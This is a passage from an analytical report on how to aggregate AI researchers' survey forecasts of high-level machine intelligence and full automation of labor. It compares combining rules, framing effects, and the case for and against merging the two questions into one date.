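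The group's 90% year is less secure. Six of the eight forecasters named a year, and their answers have a mean of 2164 and a median of 2160. The other two gave no year because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving. If their answers are counted as later than the other six, the median becomes 2225.

The choice of curve can also change the result when the combining rule stays the same. Fitting a gamma curve to each of the eight forecasts and then taking the geometric mean of odds raises the chance of AGI by 2100 from 82% to 89%, and gives 10%, 50% and 90% years of 2024, 2043 and 2104. That 10% year is earlier than any forecaster's own, which ranged from 2025 to 2028. A geometric mean of odds always lies between the lowest and highest probability in the group, so the rule can't have produced that date by itself. The gamma curves must have risen too early for some of the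 forecasters. They also had to climb towards 100% for the two who doubted that AGI would ever come, which helps explain why the combined 90% year is six decades earlier than the average of the 90% years the others named.

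## Which combining rule is best justified

An analyst may want the combined curve to describe what a group of researchers believes, or to give the most accurate forecast possible from their answers. The best combining rule can depend on which of these the analyst wants.

### Describing a group and forecasting an event

*Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) illustrates the difference with an example. Two forecasters each have one piece of evidence about an event that the other hasn't seen. The pieces of evidence are numbers, x and y, each drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The event has probability Φ(x + y), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

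Suppose both distributions have a variance of 1 and both numbers turn out to be 1. Each forecaster has to allow for not knowing the other number, and so gives Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Someone who knew both numbers would give Φ(2), or 98%.

Both forecasters said 76%, so the mean of probabilities, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 76% as the group's belief. The best forecast is 98%, because it accounts for the forecasters having different evidence. Neither of them believes 98%, so publishing it as their opinion would misreport them.

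Survey papers often aim both to forecast AI progress accurately and to report what researchers believe. Zhang and colleagues chose the median of parameters partly because they had seen evidence that it was more accurate. But they also warn that their respondents' forecasts may not be accurate, and they value the survey for showing what the people building AI think, since those beliefs could shape research priorities. For reporting beliefs, it doesn't matter which rule predicts best.

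The median of curves has the plainest meaning as a description of a group, because half the respondents have a 50% year before the aggregate date and half have one after it. The mean of probabilities also describes the group, but its aggregate date is harder to explain. The median of parameters does not describe the group, because its date depends on how the analyst writes the formula for the curve.

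Choosing a rule for forecasting is harder, and most of the arguments below are about that.

### The mean of probabilities

One argument for the mean of probabilities is that the analyst can't tell which respondents are right. If exactly one respondent's curve is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct, the laws of probability give the average of the curves as the forecast. Disagreement among respondents then makes the forecast more uncertain, as it should.

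Averaging also comes with a guarantee about the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, if two respondents give 10% and 70%, the mean is 40%.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two respondents' scores | 0.45 | 0.25 |
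| Score of the mean | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The mean beats the average respondent by 0.09 either way. This margin is the variance of their two probabilities, so the mean never scores worse than the average respondent, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. The median can score worse than the average respondent. If three people say 0%, 0% and 100% and the event happens, their scores average 0.67, while the mean scores 0.44 and the median scores 1, the worst possible.

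Taylor and Meng prove a similar guarantee for whole curves under another widely used score. The guarantee holds whether the analyst averages the curves vertically, horizontally or at an angle, so it supports averaging in general but doesn't favour averaging probabilities over averaging quantiles.

The main objection to averaging is that it can turn calibrated forecasts into an uncalibrated one. A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Earlier work had shown in special cases that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, and Gneiting and Ranjan extend this result. In their example with two pieces of evidence, both forecasters are calibrated, but their average is closer to 50% than the evidence justifies unless the two numbers cancel out exactly.

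An analyst can check the calibration of date forecasts by looking up the probability each curve had reached when its event happened. Over many forecasts, these values should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which gives them a variance of 1/12. If they bunch in the middle, the variance is smaller and the curves were too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan show that, roughly speaking, averaging probabilities tends to make curves wider in this sense. If each researcher's curve had the right width, the combined curve would therefore tend to have a 10% year that is too early and a 90% year that is too late.

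But individual curves are usually too narrow. Han and Budescu (2019), in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*, review studies of probability judgments and conclude that people are mostly overconfident, though the degree depends on the question. In an experiment on stock prices, people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. The gap between a respondent's 10% and 90% years is an 80% interval, so on that evidence it would be somewhat too narrow, and the extra width from averaging would help correct it.

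However, the extra width would be the right size only by luck, because it depends on how much the respondents disagree rather than on how overconfident they are. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend methods with an adjustable width, such as passing the averaged probabilities through a curve from the beta family. They tested such methods on daily temperatures in Seattle and returns on the S&P 500 share index, using past forecasts with known outcomes to set the adjustment. HLMI forecasts have no such record, so the adjustment can't be set this way.

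### When to push the forecast away from 50%

Extremizing means moving a combined probability further from 50%. In the example with two pieces of evidence, this would mean raising 76% to 98%. Whether it is justified depends on why forecasters disagree. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) argue that differences in what people know or how they think often contribute more to disagreement than random error does. In their model, forecasters have partly overlapping sources of information.

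Whether extremizing helps depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If both forecasters in the example had seen the same number, 76% would already be the best forecast and extremizing would make it worse. Researchers who publish at the same conferences read many of the same papers and can try many of the same models, so their evidence probably overlaps heavily, though ESPAI doesn't measure how much.

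Symmetric extremizing, such as squaring the odds, leaves a probability of 50% unchanged, so it doesn't change the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%. The next table shows the result of squaring the odds at the three points that Adamczewski gives for the published 2023 HLMI curve.

| Year | Published probability | With the odds squared |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 6% |
| 2047 | 50% | 50% |
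| 2110 | 80% | 94% |

Squaring is an arbitrary choice, and a milder adjustment would change the figures less, but in the same direction. If the mean of probabilities is underconfident in this symmetric way, the published 10% date is too early, while the 2047 date is unaffected.

### The average of quantiles

Averaging quantiles gives a narrower curve than averaging probabilities, which addresses the objection about excess width. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Taylor and Meng review comparisons from several fields.

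| What people or models forecast | More accurate rule |
|---|---|
| Macroeconomic variables, surveys of professional forecasters | Average of quantiles |
| Quarterly growth and inflation, with forecasts weighted by past scores | Average of quantiles |
| Electricity prices, two studies | Mean of probabilities |
| Electricity prices, a later study | Average of quantiles |
| Wave height | About equal |
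| Quantities from many fields, judged by experts | Mean of probabilities |

The result in the top row comes from *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, which proposed averaging quantiles in the expectation that the mean of probabilities would be too wide. The bottom row summarises several analyses by Roger Cooke and others, who found the mean of probabilities noticeably more accurate and warn that averaged quantiles understate uncertainty. Taylor and Meng conclude that the better rule has to be tested empirically for each application.

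The bottom row is the closest match to ESPAI because it covers experts in many fields giving distributions for uncertain quantities. Professional economic forecasters are also experts, but they predict the same few variables repeatedly and soon learn how accurate they were, while researchers forecasting HLMI get no such feedback.

Even if the accuracy evidence had favoured quantiles, a plain average of them wouldn't work for ESPAI, because a few very late answers would determine the result.

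### The median of curves

The median's resistance to outliers matters more in ESPAI than in a small panel of trained forecasters. Respondents answer quickly, sometimes misread the question and can type any number. An analyst who can't tell careful answers from careless ones has good reason to limit the influence of each.

The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far the minority's estimates are from the majority's. The next table shows three invented groups of 100 researchers, each of whom gives the probability of HLMI by some early year. The trimmed mean leaves out the ten highest and ten lowest probabilities and averages the rest.

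| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 say 1%, 40 say 5% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 60 say 1%, 40 say 90% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 1% |
| 95 say 1%, 5 say 90% | 5.5% | 1% | 1% |

In the second group, 40 of the 100 researchers think HLMI is almost certain by that year, yet the median is the same as if those 40 had said 5%. This is a serious fault in a forecast that someone will use to prepare for HLMI. Unless there is reason to think all 40 are mistaken, the median of 1% is far too low.

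The case for the median is stronger in the third group, because five people in a hundred may have misunderstood the question. The trimmed mean suits both groups because it drops a small fringe but keeps a large minority. Taylor and Meng also describe trimming as a way to control the width of a combined forecast, since leaving out the outermost forecasts narrows it and leaving out the innermost ones widens it. The analyst still has to decide how many forecasts to drop, and should do so before seeing how the choice affects the date.

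### The geometric mean of odds

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is how it handles new evidence. Suppose two respondents give 10% and 50%, and then both learn something that doubles the odds of the event. Their probabilities rise to 18% and 67%.

| | Before the evidence | Update the combined forecast | Update each person, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 40% | 40% |
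| Mean of probabilities | 30% | 46% | 42% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether people learn the evidence before or after the analyst combines their forecasts. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity and have long used it to compare rules. The mean of probabilities lacks it, which is awkward for a rule that is supposed to represent a group's rational belief. The median has it when the number of respondents is odd, because doubling everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle.

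The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme probabilities, which is an advantage if the person who gives one can tell a one-in-a-thousand doubt from a one-in-a-million doubt. An employee who has seen a finished result may be able to. But ESPAI analysts can't distinguish that person from someone who typed 100 because it was quick. Capping the probabilities limits the effect of careless answers but also removes much of the sensitivity that was the reason for using the rule. The rule therefore suits a small group of practised forecasters who choose their numbers carefully, such as the eight members of Samotsvety, better than a survey of thousands.

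### Tests on questions with known answers

Several researchers have compared combining rules on questions that have since resolved, which provides evidence beyond arguments about calibration and outliers. Tidwell's dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, is the closest match to ESPAI because its forecasters predicted when something would happen and gave only a few judgments each.

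Zhang and colleagues cite the dissertation, together with a 2020 paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore, as evidence that the median of parameters is more accurate than the mean of probabilities. But the dissertation's abstract doesn't mention the median of parameters. It reports that a mixture of the forecasters' distributions, fitted with a Dirichlet-multinomial model, did best across a variety of measures. The Dirichlet-multinomial is a standard Bayesian model for amounts divided among categories, which would be periods of time in a date forecast.

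A mixture of distributions is closer to the mean of probabilities than to any median, though the Bayesian fitting makes it a different method, and it can also give more weight to forecasters with more expertise. The dissertation's main result therefore weakly supports the ESPAI rule and does not support the median of parameters. Anyone citing the dissertation for the median of parameters would need to point to the specific comparison.

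Tidwell also found that individual forecasts were more accurate when the questionnaire's dates were fixed, but combined forecasts were more accurate when different people got different, randomly chosen dates. Tidwell suggests that random dates help average out the errors caused by any one set. ESPAI gives everyone in the fixed-years framing the same three dates for a given question, so its combined curve can't benefit from this averaging.

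In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues tested a large set of rules on three collections of yes-or-no forecasts. For two of these collections, the experts researched each question, gave a private estimate, discussed their reasons with a group and then gave a second private estimate, along with upper and lower bounds. Most of the rules were averages of the experts' probabilities, weighted by signs of good judgment such as the quality of their reasoning, their willingness to change an estimate, and their prior knowledge.

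Most of the rules performed very similarly on accuracy, calibration and informativeness, though a couple were consistently among the best or worst. Most also beat both the simple mean and the median. The improvement therefore came largely from knowing more about the experts, and ESPAI collects little of that information. These results give an ESPAI analyst no strong reason to prefer either the mean or the median.

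Another option is to weight people by past accuracy, which Hanea and colleagues report has worked well when experts forecast measurable quantities. When they forecast probabilities of events, telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes many more test questions. The near-term milestones in AI surveys could serve as test questions, but each respondent in the 2019 survey forecast only three of them. Milestone forecasts also had no significant correlation with HLMI forecasts in the main sample, so it isn't clear that skill at one would carry over to the other.

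Overall, the evidence best supports the mean of probabilities as a forecasting rule for ESPAI. It has a guarantee that the median lacks, it did well in the comparisons most like ESPAI, and individuals' usual overconfidence offsets at least some of its excess width. The case is much stronger for the middle of the curve than for the 10% and 90% years, where any excess width does the most harm. A lightly trimmed mean is a reasonable alternative if careless answers are a concern. The median of curves is better for describing opinion.

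### What the mathematics milestone can settle

Forecasts for AI milestones have begun to resolve, and we may be able to use them to choose between the rules. The 2023 ESPAI included a question about AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. Grace and colleagues' combined curve reached 50% in 2050, 27 years after the survey.

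It took less than three. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

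People outside the survey also expected a longer wait. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

If a milestone arrives early, that is evidence for the rule that gave early arrival more probability. Suppose the mean of probabilities gave the milestone an 8% chance of arriving within three years, the median of curves gave it 2%, and it did arrive in that time. An analyst who began with no preference between the rules should now favour the mean by 4 to 1, because the outcome was four times as likely under it. These figures are invented, but the mean typically gives early arrival a higher probability than the median does.

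Milestones that fail to arrive also count as evidence. If the two rules give the same 8% and 2% for another milestone and it hasn't happened after three years, the evidence slightly favors the second rule, by 98 to 92. After 22 such cases, the first rule's 4-to-1 lead from the mathematics milestone is gone. That milestone attracts attention because it came so early, and choosing a rule based on it alone would ignore the milestones that didn't come early.

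The milestones that arrive first can be misleading. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that two milestones from the 2016 survey had resolved by January 2022, both earlier than forecast.

| Milestone | 50% date from the 2016 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the human benchmark on Atari games | Late 2033 | March 2020 |
| Beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker | Mid-2021 | July 2019 |

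The respondents had expected 3.92 milestones to resolve by then (95% interval 1 to 7), but only two did. This points toward too much optimism about AI progress, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two resolved milestones alone make the respondents look too pessimistic because any early check includes milestones that arrived sooner than expected and misses the late ones.

The comparison also can't rank the rules, because all its dates come from one of them, the median of parameters. Switching to the mean of probabilities would usually raise the forecast probability of an early arrival, which would improve the score for Atari and worsen it for milestones that were still unresolved.

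A fair test would include every milestone from an edition of the survey, whether or not it had arrived, and score each rule's probabilities for the same date. The analyst would need to fix the list and the date before looking at the results. Han and Budescu suggest reporting what share of the individual forecasters a combined forecast beats, which would make the scores easier to interpret. They demonstrated this measure with 60 accounting students who had forecast the prices of 40 stocks and, among other questions, examined whether to use the mean or the median. The measure would also work for milestones, but stock prices a few months ahead are too unlike HLMI for that experiment to settle which rule to use.

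Deciding when a milestone counts as reached would be harder. Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose to. A lab may never try, so nobody can be sure when that point has passed. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues changed the wording to ask when a milestone would be achieved and made public. That date is easier to check but later by definition.

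The milestones are also correlated. A general speed-up in AI would bring many of them forward at once, so a score based on 30 milestones might amount to little more than one observation about the pace of progress. If nearly all respondents underestimated that pace, their errors would not cancel out under any of these rules. The rule that gave most weight to the earliest forecasts would score best, but it might not do so again in a period when progress was slower than expected.

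## Combining answers to differently worded questions

The 2023 HLMI date comes from averaging the curves of two groups who answered differently worded questions, which requires choosing how much weight to give each wording. ESPAI weights the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings equally and publishes separate results for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski also combines HLMI and FAOL, and gets a 50% date of 2073, 26 years after the published HLMI date and 43 years before the published FAOL date.

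### The size of the framing effect

In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report the 50% date for HLMI separately for each framing. It was 2040 (17 years away) for respondents who were given probabilities and 2057 (34 years away) for those who were given years. AI Impacts had made the same comparison in 2022.

| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Combined |
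|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | 29 | 46 | 37 |
| 2023 survey | 17 | 34 | 24 |

The two groups' dates were 17 years apart in both surveys, but the fixed-years group's date was 1.6 times as far away as the other group's in 2022 and twice as far away in 2023. Both groups' waits fell by 12 years between the surveys, so the finding that expectations moved earlier doesn't depend on the framing. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 waits is shorter than the combined wait from 2022.

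For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each respondent's 50% year for HLMI on question framing, controlling for region, seniority, gender and citations. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34. Since e^(−0.34) is 0.71, respondents given that framing expected HLMI about 29% sooner than otherwise similar people in the other group. The p-value was 0.044, which would be weak evidence alone. The case for a real effect in 2016 is stronger because the framing changed the answers to every forecasting question in the survey, as well as in the pilot studies.

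Curve fitting did not create the gap. For the 2023 fixed-years respondents, a straight line between the average raw probabilities for 20 and 40 years crosses 50% after about 35 years, almost the same as the 34 years from the fitted curves.

The effect also appears in questions about much nearer events. In Adamczewski's plot of the 2023 answers about retail salespeople, 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave at least a 50% chance that the job would be automated by 2043, while the median probability for that year in the fixed-years group was 50%. For 2073, the median probability in the fixed-years group was 90%, but more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a year before 2073 for a 90% chance.

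One possible cause is that the wording of the fixed-probabilities question implies that the chance will eventually reach 90%. Someone who doubts this may name a year anyway instead of typing "never".

### What equal weighting does to the date

Two simple curves show how the weights affect the date. Suppose the fixed-probabilities group's combined curve is 1 − 2^(−t/17) and the fixed-years group's is 1 − 2^(−t/34), which reach 50% after 17 and 34 years. If w is the weight on the fixed-years curve, the merged curve reaches 50% when

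w × (1 − 2^(−t/34)) + (1 − w) × (1 − 2^(−t/17)) = 0.5.

Writing x for 2^(−t/34) makes this easy to solve, because 2^(−t/17) is then x². The equation becomes

w × x + (1 − w) × x² = 0.5.

With equal weights, this becomes x + x² = 1, so x = 0.618 and t = 34 × log₂(1/0.618), or 23.6 years. At that point the fixed-probabilities curve has reached 61.8% and the fixed-years curve 38.2%, which average 50%.

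| Weight on the fixed-years curve | Years until 50% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 2040 |
| One third | 21.0 | 2044 |
| Half | 23.6 | 2047 |
| Two thirds | 26.6 | 2050 |
| All | 34 | 2057 |

The real curves have different shapes, but the simple ones give a result close to the published 24 years. Using them to combine 2022's 29 and 46 years with equal weights gives about 36 years, close to the published 37.

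Giving one framing twice the weight of the other moves the date by about 3 years in either direction. Dropping a framing altogether moves it by 7 or 10 years, more than the choice between a mean and a median has moved the HLMI date.

Because ESPAI splits respondents evenly between the framings, averaging all the HLMI curves gives each framing about half the weight. In a survey with an uneven split, the same method would give more weight to the larger group's framing. To weight the framings equally, an analyst would have to average each group's curves first and then average the two results.

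### Whether one framing deserves more weight

The two framings get equal weight because Grace and colleagues still didn't know in 2023 which was more accurate. If each is equally likely to be the better guide, half each is the natural choice. An analyst with evidence for one framing should give it more weight.

Recent forecasting records indirectly support the fixed-probabilities framing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated the pace of progress. If AI researchers generally forecast dates that are too late, the fixed-probabilities framing should be more accurate because it produces earlier dates.

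But any change that moved the dates earlier, even an arbitrary one, would look better by that standard. The result would show that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, but not that people report their beliefs more faithfully when they name years. Forecasts about the next 18 months are also weak evidence about an event that the same researchers place decades away.

The milestone questions allow a more direct test of the two framings. Each of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey got about 250 forecasts, split randomly into about 125 per framing. Analysts could score both groups' probabilities for the same tasks on the same date. A period of fast progress would still favour the framing that gives earlier dates, so they would need to repeat the test over periods of faster and slower AI progress. Until such results exist, equal weights are reasonable for the headline forecast if the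 analyst also publishes the two separate dates.

### How closely HLMI and FAOL match

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings are about the same event, so combining the answers is easy to justify. Whether HLMI and FAOL are also the same event is debatable.

The organisers designed the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about occupations as two routes to the same forecast. Grace and colleagues list three ways the 2016 questionnaire elicited predictions about HLMI: asking about it directly, asking when all occupations could be automated, and asking about recent progress that analysts could extrapolate. The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire puts the questions on occupations under the heading "HLMI via jobs".

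If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so its probability should be at least as high in every year. Yet in every edition of the survey, the results put FAOL later than HLMI.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | HLMI share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 73% |
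| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 70% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 69% |

Grace and colleagues say the gap would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions refer to the same event. That effect would be about four times as large as the 17-year gap between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities dates for HLMI. But they also list several differences between the questions that might have led respondents to forecast different things.

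Only the HLMI question included the assumption of no disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse of research funding could reasonably give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI.

Disruption can't explain most of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. By 2051, the HLMI curve is above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%. If disruption were the only difference between the two events, the chance of FAOL by 2051 would be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI. For the chance of FAOL to be as low as 20%, the chance of no disruption could be at most 40%, so respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption within 28 years severe enough to hold up automation.

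Before giving dates, FAOL respondents had to name one of the last occupations to become automatable. In 2023 they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates. HLMI respondents were not asked this and may have pictured the typical task instead of the hardest one.

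Some respondents may have thought of physical work as part of occupations but not as part of tasks. If so, their answers to the HLMI question are dates for an easier event than the one it describes.

**Adoption.** Others may have dated the point when employers actually replace people, despite the instructions.

The 2016 results on AI researchers help narrow this down, because Grace and colleagues report some of the dates separately according to where respondents took their first degree.

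| Years until a 50% chance, 2016 survey | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Automation of AI researchers | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

HLMI covers every task, including those of an AI researcher, so the second row should never be later than the first. In both regions it is at least 50 years later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question that year, so the regional figures are rough, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

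Most of the gap therefore seems to exist even when respondents consider a single occupation that is mostly computer work. This counts against physical work as the main explanation, and against the idea that the gap comes only from the word "all" in the FAOL question. Respondents may be thinking about adoption, or regarding a job as more than the sum of its tasks. They may also find it harder to imagine machines replacing them in their own job than to accept an abstract statement about tasks.

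A future survey could test most of these explanations by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the FAOL question. One group could answer it without the questions on specific occupations, another with the assumption of no disruption, and a third with a reminder that physical work counts. If one of these changes closed most of the gap, analysts would know whether they were dealing with two events or one.

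### How Adamczewski merges the two

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of the question of when machines will be able to do all human work, and merges the answers.

1. Fit a flexible curve to each respondent's three answers, for both questions.
2. Resample the FAOL answers so that they carry as much weight as the HLMI answers.
3. Put both sets together and take the median of curves.

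The first step is necessary because the fixed-years questions on HLMI and FAOL end at different horizons, so there are no answers about the same late year to pool.

The second step corrects for the number of people who answered each question. Without reweighting, HLMI would have

1,714 / (1,714 + 774) = 69%

of the weight. That share reflects how the organisers divided up the questions and has nothing to do with which question is the better guide. To match the HLMI group, each FAOL answer has to count about 2.2 times on average. Because each question was also split between the two framings, the merged sample consists of four groups with about a quarter of the weight each.

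An analyst could get the same balance without the small random variation that resampling introduces by giving each FAOL curve a weight of 2.2 and taking a weighted median. Either way, the FAOL figures come from 774 people, so a band for sampling error will be too narrow unless the copies of an answer are treated as one respondent.

The result appears in the same table as the dates from the earlier method.

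| | Curves | Combining rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible | Median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The top row also uses a different combining rule and different curves from the other two, so it isn't simply a compromise between them. In the 80% column, the merged date of 2103 is earlier than both of the dates below it, which averaging the two lower curves could never produce.

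The lower rows are enough to estimate a merged curve that uses the mean of probabilities. In 2048, HLMI is just over 50% and FAOL just under 20%, so their average is about 35%. In 2103, HLMI is just under 80% and FAOL just under 50%, so their average is just under 65%. Adamczewski's merged curve is at 20% in 2048 and 80% in 2103, whereas the ESPAI rule would give about 35% and 65%. The range from 2048 to 2103 is narrow largely because Adamczewski's curve uses the median.

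The 50% date depends much less on the rule. The average of the two lower curves is about 36% in 2051 and 65% in 2110. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2080. Both curves rise more slowly over time, so their average would reach 50% somewhat earlier, probably close to 2073. Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from including the FAOL answers.

By the same estimate, weighting the two questions equally moves the merged date roughly a decade later. If HLMI kept 69% of the weight, the straight line would cross 50% in about 2068 instead of 2080.

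### Why the table gives 2110 for FAOL

The 50% date for FAOL in Adamczewski's table is 2110, but the published figure is 2116. Adamczewski labels the row as the previous method and quotes 2116 later in the same report, but doesn't explain the difference.

The most likely source is the software. Adamczewski rewrote the analysis from scratch because the old version was notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. The rewrite could easily have introduced small differences in cleaning or fitting, as happened when AI Impacts revised the 2022 HLMI date by a year.

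The FAOL curve is so flat that a small difference in probability can move the forecast date by several years. In Adamczewski's version, the curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, an average of about half a percentage point a year, and it rises more slowly towards the end of that period. A six-year difference in the date therefore corresponds to less than three percentage points of probability.

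Anyone citing the survey should use 2116, the date in the paper. The 2110 figure is suitable only for comparisons within Adamczewski's table.

### The case for a single figure

Adamczewski's main argument for merging is that most readers will remember one number, however many a paper reports. If it reports two, people can choose the one that suits them.

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint to see which of the two dates they used. Eleven gave no figures from the survey, two gave figures on other topics, and the other seven reported one or both dates.

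| Dates reported | Articles |
|---|---|
| HLMI only | 6 |
| HLMI and FAOL | 1 |
| FAOL only | 0 |

Seven articles is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If a coin toss had decided which date appeared in each of the six articles that used a single date, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all six using the same one.

The count does not show that the writers were being selective, since the preprint's abstract gives the HLMI date first, more people answered that question, and HLMI is closer to the usual idea of human-level AI. But a reader who sees only 2047 still will not know that another group, randomly drawn from the same researchers and asked about occupations, gave a date 69 years later.

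Adamczewski also argues that anyone who objects to merging answers that depend on wording should object to the headline date of 2047 as well. ESPAI has always merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers in its headline dates, although they differ by a factor of two for HLMI.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The answers to "What is the chance by 2043?" and "When does the chance reach 50%?" are points on the same curve, so any difference in the forecasts must come from how people respond to the wording. But the answers about HLMI and FAOL describe the same curve only if tasks and occupations are related in the way the organisers assumed and the assumption of no disruption makes no difference. Adamczewski seems to recognise that the case is inconclusive, and expresses only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement.

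### The case against merging

A merged date may not match anyone's view. The merged curve reaches 50% in 2073, but the four groups' raw medians for that year are far apart. The median respondent asked about HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing expected a 90% chance by then, while the median respondent asked about FAOL in the fixed-years framing gave 10%. The other two groups fall between them, with HLMI at 50% or more and FAOL below 50%.

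An average can be useful even when it describes no individual. If the groups disagree only because of wording, and each wording is equally likely to produce the better forecast, 50% is a sensible probability for 2073. But if the groups were thinking of different events, the merged figure is not a forecast of either. For example, if FAOL respondents were estimating when employers will have replaced their workers, the merged date would fall between the year when machines can do the work and the year when they are actually doing it.

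The assumption of no disruption causes a similar problem because it applies only to the HLMI half of the merged curve. If someone planning for the future adds an allowance for disruption, they count the risk twice for the FAOL half, but if they leave it out, they ignore the risk for the HLMI half.

The merged date also depends on which questions the organisers asked. The 2016 survey included a third way of estimating when HLMI would arrive, based on recent progress, which Adamczewski's merger leaves out. If every wording deserves equal weight, that one should have received a third of the total. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its panel about AGI, using yet another definition. There is no natural list of wordings to average over, so adding a question to a survey could move the merged date even if no researcher had changed their mind.

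AI Impacts says on its page about the 2022 survey that much of the data from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is not directly comparable with its own, because the 2019 survey reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and framing effects can be large. It would be odd to accept this and still average answers about HLMI with answers about FAOL.

A more basic objection is that researchers may not have a settled opinion to measure. Adamczewski concedes that because the answers depend so heavily on wording, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". On this view, researchers work out a date only when someone asks, and the wording of the question partly determines the date they give.

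Grace and colleagues regard the framing effects as evidence that even the combined answers to any one question are not an accurate guide. They mention a related study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events, and answers to the different versions differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from some of this effect.

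Adamczewski replies that science constantly combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others, and that without some merging there would be no usable result. That is a fair defence of averaging, but it doesn't settle which answers to combine. Publishing only a merged figure would also hide the 69-year gap. If opinion is unstable, that gap is one of the survey's most informative findings, because it shows how little we should trust the date to be accurate to within a decade or two.

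On balance, the arguments favour always reporting separate dates for HLMI and FAOL as the main results. This addresses most of the worry about selective citation without assuming that the two events are the same. The merged date of 2073 is best used as a supplementary figure for readers who think both questions are about one event and have no view on which wording works better. It should appear with the two separate dates, calculated with the same curves and combining rule, so that readers can see what merging changes.

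## Reporting the result and comparing surveys

A published date often comes with a range or a shaded band, which could measure the uncertainty of the combined forecast, the disagreement among respondents or the sampling error of their average. These three differ greatly in size for the 2023 HLMI question.

| Spread | What it measures | HLMI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within the combined curve | How widely the group's forecast is spread over future years | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 |
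| Disagreement among respondents | How far apart people's probabilities are for the same year | For HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of the fixed-years group answered between 4% and 75% |
| Sampling error of the average | How much the combined curve would change with another random sample of the same size | At most about 2.4 percentage points either way in 2047 |

A single paper can show different kinds of uncertainty in its graphs. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues drew a band for sampling error around the HLMI curve, but their bars for individual milestones run from the 25% year to the 75% year. According to the caption, the bars show respondents' uncertainty, not estimation uncertainty.

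### How the bootstrap measures sampling error

The band around the HLMI curve comes from a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the survey by drawing new samples from its respondents.

1. Draw as many respondents as the survey had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
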